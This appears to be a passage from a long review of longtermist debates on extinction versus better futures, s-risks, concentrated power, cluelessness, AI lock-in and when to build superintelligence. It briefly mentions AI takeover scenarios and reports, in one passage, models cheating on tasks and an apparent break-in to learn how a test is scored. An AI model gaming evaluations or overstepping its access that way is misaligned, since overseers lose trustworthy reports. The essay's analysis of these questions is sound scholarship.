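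MacAskill replies that improving the quality of the future is more neglected than ensuring survival. The US government values preventing a death at about $10 million, so in principle Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to their best use. Toby Tremlett, who ran the discussion, objected that officials use the $10 million figure to compare ordinary safety measures, and that it means little for extinction. That seems right, but MacAskill's argument only requires that most people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies.

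In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) estimates that about ten people work specifically on near-best futures. The blogger, who now works for Forethought, supposes a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that a surviving civilisation reaches a near-best future, with other futures 1% as good. He calculates that the extinction risk then reduces expected value as much as a 1.9-percentage-point fall in the chance of a near-best future would. His premises give about 1.2 points, which slightly strengthens his case.

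A count of ten leaves out many people, though. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* for the same debate noted that nearly every political movement is trying to steer humanity toward a better future. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are thinking about how to live with AI that can do everything humans can.

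MacAskill also remembers when preventing AI takeover looked hopeless. He was sceptical himself, and there were almost no organisations to work for or give to, but within about a decade there were dozens. This is some reason to explore a new field before dismissing it, though people are more likely to remember the fields that took off than the ones that didn't. Mogensen raised a deeper problem in the symposium, that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo a change in values or institutions. MacAskill's answer works only if some values or institutions become locked in fairly soon.

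Other critics doubt that anyone knows what to aim for. Tremlett observed that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, whereas most moral views favour avoiding extinction. Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, offered the "cynical and oversimplified" view that attempts to redirect the future are long-term power grabs by people with particular values.

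MacAskill agrees that people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to one now. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future. Existential risk would be very low there, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. This proposal answers Tremlett's worry better than John's, since somebody still has to decide what counts as careful reflection. It also brings the two priorities closer together, because very low existential risk is part of the goal.

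### The Existential Choices debate

The symposium was part of a debate on the EA Forum from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users rated their agreement, from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", that extra work would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" than by improving futures in which "we" survive. Since "we" meant all intelligent life that began on Earth, a takeover by AIs that matter morally would count as survival.

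MacAskill explained in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that, on that definition, most AI safety work counts as improving the future. He expected few people who understood the statement to agree with it. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement, though he held that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely thought the definition changed the meaning of the question, so he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly. The week's vote is a poor measure of what participants wanted done, because two people who both wanted more AI safety work could vote on opposite sides.

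Even participants who used the same definition gave very different estimates. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% if there is no global moratorium, because he expects AI to destroy the biosphere and doubts that the AIs left behind would matter morally.

Commenters repeatedly raised tractability. Buck Shlegeris thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but "much less tractable", and several others voted for extinction work for similar reasons. Shiller favored improving the future because so few people work on it. The philosopher David Mathers wrote that he had no idea, which another participant called the most honest answer.

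The user jackva complained in *jackva's quick takes* that settling the question would change little, because few projects affect only survival or only quality, and that discussing it in public could put people off. The first point is partly right, since aligning AI and preventing war can each help with both. But a donor choosing between pandemic defences and rights for digital minds does have to weigh survival against quality.

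### Preventing the worst futures first

Some longtermists give priority to a third goal, preventing s-risks. MacAskill's model doesn't naturally include this goal, because his examples assume that the future will be good on average if humanity survives. If F is negative, a higher chance of survival lowers the expected value. With F at −10%, raising S from 80% to 100% lowers it from −8% to −10%.

Some versions of the moral premise are stronger than others. Negative utilitarians think that only reducing suffering ultimately matters. A more moderate version is close to the asymmetry, and Michael St Jules defended something like it in the debate. He argued that preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, while the welfare of an astronomical number of later beings may be at stake if civilisation survives.

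The empirical premise is that a surviving civilisation might create vast suffering, and that people can do something about it now. Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they treat livestock. Another commenter, JoA, thought that futures run by humans or AIs could contain vastly more suffering than today's world, so preventing extinction might do more harm than good. But JoA noted that animals would keep suffering on an Earth without people, and that aliens with worse values might eventually settle the space humanity left empty.

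Colbourn asked why supporters of this view don't try to make extinction more likely. John Salter, who expects the future to be bad on balance, answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing. St Jules added that people can argue against work to prevent extinction without breaking any such rule.

MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but suspects that work on improving good futures should usually come first, though he says he is far from certain. He gives three reasons. He estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, not infinitely more. He expects future people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. And s-risks are hard to reduce; many people who worked on them have concluded that they are "clueless" about what helps.

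MacAskill's weights don't settle the matter without an estimate of how much suffering the future will contain. Suppose 99% of future experience is happiness and 1% is equally intense suffering. Even if suffering has a weight of 10, the total is 99 − 10 = 89. If 10% is suffering, the total is 90 − 40 = 50 with a weight of 4 and 90 − 100 = −10 with a weight of 10. So people who accept MacAskill's ethics could still put s-risks first if they were more pessimistic about how future societies will treat the minds they create. His third reason also creates a problem for him, because the same kind of cluelessness could also undermine the case for working to make good futures better.

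### From extinction to concentrated power

In May 2026, Hutchinson said that longtermists had usually concentrated on events that would kill everyone ten years earlier, but now talked much more about extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to take control. In MacAskill's terms, that is mostly a threat to Flourishing, because human rulers generally have uses for other humans and so are less likely than a misaligned AI to kill everyone.

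She found some good reasons for the change. Alignment looks more promising than it did. Models can work out what people want from a short, vague request, and when their goals differ from ours, they are usually understandable, such as cheating to complete a task. More people also work on alignment, so each additional person may matter less. AI progress has been fast but continuous, so ambitious people have time to see that controlling superintelligence would be useful and to plan for it, while governments have little time to adapt. And the US federal government respects the separation of powers less, and is more hostile to AI safety laws, than she would have expected at this stage.

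The Hugging Face break-in and the UK AI Security Institute's test both happened two months after her post. They weaken the claim that alignment is going well, though breaking in to learn how a test is scored is the kind of understandable misbehaviour she described.

She trusted the other causes of her change in view less. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power at AI companies vivid, even to people who should have expected it. American politics has become more tribal, which makes protecting democracy feel urgent. Worrying about concentrated power also helps longtermists work with people who find extinction far-fetched, which gives them a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise it. None of this shows that the danger has grown. She ended up giving somewhat more priority to risks that wouldn't cause extinction, while worrying that she was partly following the mood around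 her.

MacAskill replied that the shift is partly a correction. He estimated that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing concentrated power. But 16 people he surveyed in February 2026 ranked concentrated power as a slightly higher priority. Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, doubted that the change was simply a move away from extinction. He remembered more discussion of positive visions a decade ago, and thought the movement had been unusually preoccupied with extinction two or three years before Hutchinson wrote.

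How bad concentrated power would be depends partly on the earlier question about convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and bringing it about. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear a dictator's effect on the far future, however much people would suffer in the meantime.

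## Can far-future effects be predicted well enough to act on?

Anyone who wants to prevent a permanent dictatorship, or to steer humanity towards a near-best future, is betting that something people do now will still matter in thousands or millions of years. They also have to know whether its effects will be good or bad. Longtermists disagree about both, and some have given up on predicting anything except whether humanity survives, or on predicting anything at all.

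### Do the effects wash out?

Most changes fade. For example, the next government repeals a law, or someone else would have made the same discovery ten years later. Some changes last, but they tend to be trivial. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, mentions a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which could easily still be there in a million years. Changes that are both durable and important are much harder to find.

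Tarsney's $1 million comparison gives an idea of how long the benefit would have to last. Spent on public health programmes in poor countries, the money would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on existential risk, it would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which his "far future" begins. Two kinds of event could cancel that benefit from then on. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another species might have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

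If people never leave Earth, the value of the existential risk grant is roughly

p × v ÷ r,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the value of civilisation per year, which he puts at six billion years of healthy life. He makes p extremely small on purpose. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The grant then does more good than public health only if r is below 0.000000012, which means one cancelling event every 80 million years or so.

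Space settlement raises the threshold to 0.000135 a year, which is the 1.34% per century given earlier. Tarsney assumes that the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars settlers reach grows with the cube of time, so making cancelling events ten times rarer can make the grant up to 10,000 times as valuable. The table shows the grant's value as a multiple of the public health grant's.

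| Cancelling events per year | Average wait for the first | Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

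Ord's total risk of one in six per century is about 1 in 550 per year. If that rate never fell, public health would win in both columns, so with these inputs the longtermist grant wins only if the risk falls. With other inputs, it could win even at a higher risk. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation in the Solar System were worth a hundred times today's, the Earth-only grant would win at any catastrophe rate below 0.006 a year, or about 45% per century. The result depends as much on what the money can achieve as on how long the effect lasts.

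Tarsney concludes that even where the longtermist grant is the better choice, its benefits may come fairly soon. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all of them arrive within one or two million years, so longtermists may have little reason to think about billions of years. He also suspects that the effects of reforming institutions or values fade faster than the effects of survival, because later people can undo the reforms or would have made them anyway. He takes this as a reason to put survival ahead of improving the quality of the future.

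Nobody knows what r is, and a small chance of a very safe future can account for most of the expected value, as with the time of perils. Suppose someone gives space settlement a probability of one in a thousand and, if settlement happens, gives the same probability to a rate of one in a million or lower. The chance that both hold is one in a million, but the grant would then be 47 million times as good as public health. This possibility alone therefore adds 47 times the value of the public health grant to the expected value. By this reasoning, even someone who is almost certain that the effects wash out too fast should fund existential risk work.

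### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Many people distrust acting on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Fanaticism is the view that, however large a certain benefit is, a gamble with a minuscule chance of success is better if its prize is big enough. Ordinary expected value reasoning implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Its conclusions also depend heavily on how small a probability someone is willing to assign. Tarsney gave at least a one-in-a-million chance to a future in which computers powered by whole stars run vast numbers of happy minds. A reviewer of his paper suggested the probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

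But rejecting fanaticism also has unpleasant implications. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, ten lives with a 99.9% chance, a hundred with 99.9% of *that* chance, and so on. Each step looks like an obvious improvement, but after 50,000 steps the donor has swapped a certain rescue for a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² of saving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ lives. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a chain of this kind to show that every response is unpleasant. The donor can accept the final gamble, stop somewhere and so refuse to multiply the good by ten for a tiny loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better than where it began.

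Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, adds that some ways of avoiding it make the right choice depend on things the choice can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. The results of Tarsney's own rule for ignoring small probabilities similarly depend on how uncertain people are about the value that exists elsewhere. Tarsney thinks the rule probably still requires people to favour existential risk work, but that other reasonable estimates would reverse this conclusion.

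The relevant probability in this dispute is the chance that a particular donation or career makes the difference. A high p(doom), such as the Summit attendees' median of 25%, therefore isn't enough to keep AI longtermists out of the dispute, though many think it is. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, and $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, then $1 million has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. That chance is 50 million times Tarsney's deliberately low figure.

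Governments often act on chances like that. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as US officials assume, then removing a one-in-a-million risk to one person is worth $10. The case doesn't depend on an enormous future either, because if the risk is 10%, AI safety saves more of the people alive now than bednets do. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts the inputs. But the hundredth is a guess, and the reply also depends on the money lowering the risk instead of raising it.

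### When unforeseen effects don't cancel

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines helping an old woman across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children other people conceive. Those children live different lives from the children who would otherwise have been born, and have children of their own. The effects don't die away, and there is no reason to expect the good ones to balance the bad, because a sum of random steps tends to drift away from zero. If the act had 10,000 unforeseen effects, each as large as the help itself and equally likely to be good or bad, the total would typically be about 100 times as large as the help.

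Greaves doesn't think this should stop anyone from helping. For every story in which crossing the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* crossing does. The unforeseen effects therefore cancel in expectation, even though they won't cancel in fact.

That answer fails when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Her example is bednets. They save children, which adds people directly, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Any population growth could strain the environment or speed up innovation. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so nobody can treat them as cancelling out.

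Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks that someone with ambiguous evidence about long-term effects may reasonably hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. He combines this with the "maximality rule", under which one should prefer an option only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. On longtermist assumptions, a tiny change in the risk of extinction outweighs a child's life, and bednets might raise or lower that risk. Someone who cares only about the total good therefore needn't prefer bednets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which pays for treats for seriously ill children. Mogensen expects the same problem for work on extinction risks, including AI, because there is little evidence that it succeeds. He is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of these causes, but says he can't find a decision theory that takes the far future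 seriously, supports those rankings and doesn't understate the uncertainty.

The maximality rule has a known flaw. Suppose someone's probability of rain ranges from 30% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, yet the rule lets that person reject them one after the other, because each has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range. Mogensen knows this, but thinks the rival rules have problems at least as bad.

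### Does safety research at an AI company help?

AI longtermists face "complex cluelessness" when they consider a safety job at a leading AI company, because they have reasons to think that taking it would improve the far future, reasons to think it would make it worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger from AI, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed.

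The case for such work is that the people building the most powerful systems have the greatest need for ways to control them. Staff can also notice dangers early and, like Hubinger, discuss them publicly. The case against is that the work may help the company develop AI faster, since a model that reliably does what people want is easier to sell. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. A respected safety team may also reassure regulators and attract talented recruits, and competitors may then speed up to keep pace.

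An invented example shows how easily an expected benefit can become an expected harm. Suppose a team's research cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 0.01 percentage points but brings superintelligence forward by a week. If losing a year of preparation adds 0.1 points of risk, a lost week adds about 0.002, so the team lowers the risk by 0.008 points overall. If a lost year adds 2 points, a lost week adds about 0.04, so the team raises the risk by 0.03. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the team saves about eight billion lives in expectation in the first case and loses around 30 billion in the second. The break-even point is about half a percentage point per lost year. Someone with a single best guess can compare it with that figure and decide whether to join the team. Someone whose estimates range from below that figure to above it may, under Mogensen's rule, either join or decline.

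Research might help settle this case, unlike the old woman's. People can study whether a technique makes models more capable and how rivals respond to each other's releases. A researcher can also choose a topic such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, which probably speeds up development less than making them more helpful does. The problem is not unique to longtermism, because a person who cares only about those alive today still needs to know whether the job makes a takeover more likely.

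In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) doubts that more investigation will make far-future effects predictable enough to act on. He argues that many possible consequences haven't occurred to anyone, and that people have only a vague understanding of others, such as what a superintelligent civilisation would do in space. When he models an AI safety project, its overall effect is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others, and he sees no non-arbitrary way to weigh these estimates. He concludes that impartial concern for total consequences can't justify preferring any action to any other. He thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people, because they don't depend on adding up consequences across the universe.

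MacAskill and Soares have both replied that effects nobody is aware of should cancel in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one of these effects ought to change what people believe about the rest, so the rest no longer cancel in expectation. Gregory Lewis replies that intuitions about what does good only need to be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni objects that they may reflect something else, such as which ideas researchers find interesting. This bias is a real concern, but it defeats Lewis's reply only if it is strong enough to cancel out whatever real information the intuitions contain, and DiGiovanni doesn't show that it always is.

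In August 2026, the EA Forum held a contest for the best rebuttal. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize. The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni, who made the argument, so the result is better evidence that it is hard to convince them the argument is wrong than that the argument is right.

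Longtermists who reject the argument still have to say where it fails, and DiGiovanni notes that their answers lead to different work. Someone who thinks they can set aside the effects they are clueless about should probably favour near-term causes, where the remaining effects are easier to see. Someone who trusts an overall best guess should look for projects that still seem good after they account for as many strange possibilities as they can. Others may want to save their money until the situation is clearer.

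### How AI could make choices last

MacAskill's best answer to the worry that effects wash out is that advanced AI could make some choices nearly permanent. His *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) first denies that extinction is uniquely lasting. He again puts the chance that another species would replace humans above 50%, and if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On these estimates, there is roughly a one-quarter chance (0.5 × 0.5) that nobody would live here after human extinction. Otherwise, preventing extinction only changes who lives here. If the replacements would be just as good as humans, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than the simple calculation suggests.

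Rulers have lost control of the future partly because they die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that faithfully carry out their wishes. MacAskill thinks AI could remove each of these limits. A dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army robots, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever later versions of the AI seemed to drift from the constitution, the government could reload the original to check them. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions like this could pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

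Two rival countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. Such commitments could prevent wars, but they could also keep a bad treaty in force.

Rulers might not need successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could also design citizens who sincerely love the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. People might alter themselves too, and a religious zealot, for example, might choose to become incapable of doubt.

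Early claims in space could last for a different reason. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it, so the rule for allocating star systems would have lasting effects. First come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Star systems could be claimed soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

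None of these technologies has to exist when a group first takes power. A government might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Its chance of lasting depends heavily on how often a step fails. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the government needs 17 steps to last a million years and has about a 17% chance of getting there. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with each step, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

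Lock-in would also change Tarsney's comparison between survival and reform, because a reform would only have to last until the lock-in happens. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody undoes a reform, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years, but only a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred. People who expect transformative AI within a decade therefore have much more reason to work on institutions than people who expect it next century.

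### Will upheaval continue?

History gives little reason to think anyone could rule forever, and new technology has often brought down old orders. Castles and trenches protected their defenders only until attackers found ways past them. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a turbulent past is compatible with a stable future, but it doesn't show that history has a stable state to reach.

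He expects upheaval to end partly because there will eventually be nothing important left to invent. But he also expects much of the remaining technology to arrive within years or decades. Anyone trying to rule permanently would therefore have to stay in power through the fastest technical change in history before things became stable. Superintelligent advisers would help, but the ruler's rivals might have them too.

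His historical examples show that leaders often try to entrench their beliefs, but they are mixed evidence on whether leaders succeed. Catharism, a Christian sect that Pope Innocent III set out to destroy, did disappear from Europe. But Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Both queens had armies that could disobey them, so their failures are only limited evidence about a ruler whose army can't.

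The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that any power could impose stable values everywhere forever. He thinks this could come close to happening only if a single AI improved itself so suddenly that nobody could compete with it, which he considers unlikely. He also argues that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This second point matters less, because nearly any longtermist would consider a regime that lasted a billion years permanent enough.

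Even a lasting effect may have been unpredictable. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the far future, if the United States builds superintelligence first and its AI-enforced institutions preserve their liberal ideas. The founders wanted those ideas to endure, but in 1787 they could not have foreseen that AI might make them permanent. If superintelligence arrives soon, someone trying to do the same today need not predict as far ahead, but still has to guess who will hold power when it arrives. MacAskill expects events this century to settle only about a third of the variation in how good the future could be.

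## Should superintelligence be built soon, later or never?

Bostrom has given two answers to this question. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay in developing new technology is worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe slightly less likely. In 2026 he calculated that people should often accept a high risk of extinction rather than wait more than a few years for superintelligence. He still believes the risk is real, but in the earlier argument he counted everyone who might ever live, and in the later one only people alive today.

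### What delay costs on the total view

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space while nobody uses it. He estimates that the galaxies around ours could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them costs over 10¹⁴ potential lives. This sounds like a reason to hurry. But stars will shine for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a sliver of the total, while an existential catastrophe wastes nearly all of it. If the usable future lasts T years, a delay of d years is worth it when it lowers existential risk by more than

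d ÷ T.

If the future would last a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years. A ten-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by only 10⁻⁸, or a millionth of a percentage point.

The larger drawback of waiting is that something else may destroy humanity in the meantime. Ord's 2020 estimates imply about a 1 in 15 chance per century of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.7 percentage points to offset the added risk. That is 700,000 times the reduction needed to offset the wasted starlight, but someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% or more could easily expect ten years of safety work to achieve it.

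### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give existing people the longest and best lives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other causes already kill 170,000 people a day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

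He puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at 40 years. An aligned superintelligence might keep everybody's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. Much depends on the 1,400. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general condition is

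x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 in the main case), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life also becomes twice as good, the 33% limit rises to 67%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk at launch starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r. Someone's expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens after t years, are then

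(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The first part is the years they live while waiting. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the life expectancy that follows. The total is highest at

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. For example, if a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, most of whom would have survived the launch. The gain and the cost are nearly equal, so the best wait is only eight months.

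| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if the risk from superintelligence falls very quickly, and any delay can be pointless if progress in reducing it is very slow. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly, but still enough that the people who wait benefit overall.

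### Discounting, risk aversion and a late pause

The model so far values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year. If people instead value each year 3% less than the one before, the extra centuries lose most of their value, and the 97% limit drops to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, and a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year now justifies waiting 29 years instead of none. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best in both cases, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

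People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them. He models this by valuing additional years somewhat less than earlier ones, using a figure from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%. The adjustment seems weak because it extrapolates from choices about ordinary lifespans to lives of many centuries.

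The best time to pause depends on when safety research is most productive. Until advanced AI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and hope that their findings carry over. Bostrom expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months after they can test the advanced system itself, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress. He therefore finds that it is usually best to pause for months or a few years between building the system and fully deploying it. In many of his scenarios, it also helps to build the system sooner, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where advanced AI would normally be five years away, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

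A fixed date is also worse than a rule that responds to evidence. In one version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 95% chance of killing everyone fails nearly every time, but systems with risks of 10% and 20% both usually pass. Such tests could prevent the worst launches but could easily fail to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, a difference of 800 million expected deaths.

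The best date also differs between people. Suppose again that superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 70 years left should accept only 22%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the launch forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Effective anti-ageing medicine would delay it, because people who expect to live much longer anyway would have time to wait for a safer launch.

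Bostrom acknowledges that he sets aside future generations, digital minds with moral status and several stranger possibilities, and he denies that his models support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may still be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a moral parliament.

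### The same formula with everyone counted

Bostrom's formula also gives the best launch date on the total view. Individual deaths during the wait hardly affect the total, so m₀ becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If m₀ is the 0.07% implied by Ord's figures, and a successful launch ends all such danger, the best wait is 32 years for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, and about 200 years for a 50% risk falling by 1% a year. In the person-affecting model, the best wait is eight months in the first case, and launching immediately is best in the second.

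The two views imply more similar delays when safety improves quickly. If a 50% risk halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years for existing people and nine years on the total view. So people who disagree about whether unborn generations count may still agree that a pause should last several years, if they think researchers would use the time well.

Someone who expects AI successors to live good lives will also want a shorter wait. If a future run by AIs would be worth 90% as much as one run by humans, the 32-year wait drops to about ten years.

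### The people and wishes the model leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, and the 2026 paper appalled him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the caveat about future generations works as a "deniability clause", since Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one perspective implies. He wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that covers future generations, which may come too late. Bostrom has said that the second analysis might never get done.

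Bostrom defended the choice in the same online discussion. He pointed out that *Astronomical Waste* and his 2013 paper took the opposite perspective, which is even further from how governments make decisions, and asked whether his critic would condemn them too. Governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, and they often leave debts to later generations. He thinks philosophers should be free to work out what a serious position implies without adopting it.

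His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. That reply is convincing, because even a little concern for the future greatly changes the model's recommended launch date. Another participant assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, a sacrifice many parents would probably make for their grandchildren alone. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption moves the launch from eight months away to almost 11 years away and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

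Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, but people may also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but expects it to roughly cancel out, because old people would delay the launch of superintelligence for their grandchildren and young people would hurry it for their grandparents. Häggström answers that this covers only relatives who already exist. He also guesses that most people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He gives no survey evidence for this, and people do accept dangerous operations when they are ill, though few would accept the same risk on behalf of all the other patients.

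The model has gaps even for people who care only about themselves. It treats immediate death as the worst possible result, though a misaligned AI, or a human ruler with an obedient one, could do worse things to people than kill them. It also judges outcomes by their average. One reader noticed that Bostrom allows x to stand for the share of humanity that dies. An AI that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, which counts as an improvement under the simple model. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would presumably rule this out, but then that weight can't be used only to argue for an earlier launch.

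Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods already work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. Longevity research has been slow, but AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives, which he took as another reason to pause late. This answer is reasonable, but the simple model still compares superintelligence with a world in which medicine never improves.

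### Who agreed to the operation?

Surgeons normally ask for a patient's consent before operating. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the company's models may put at risk.

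Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think each person should have a veto, because that would block nearly every large project. By 2026 he was suggesting that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complained that Bostrom had written nothing about consent.

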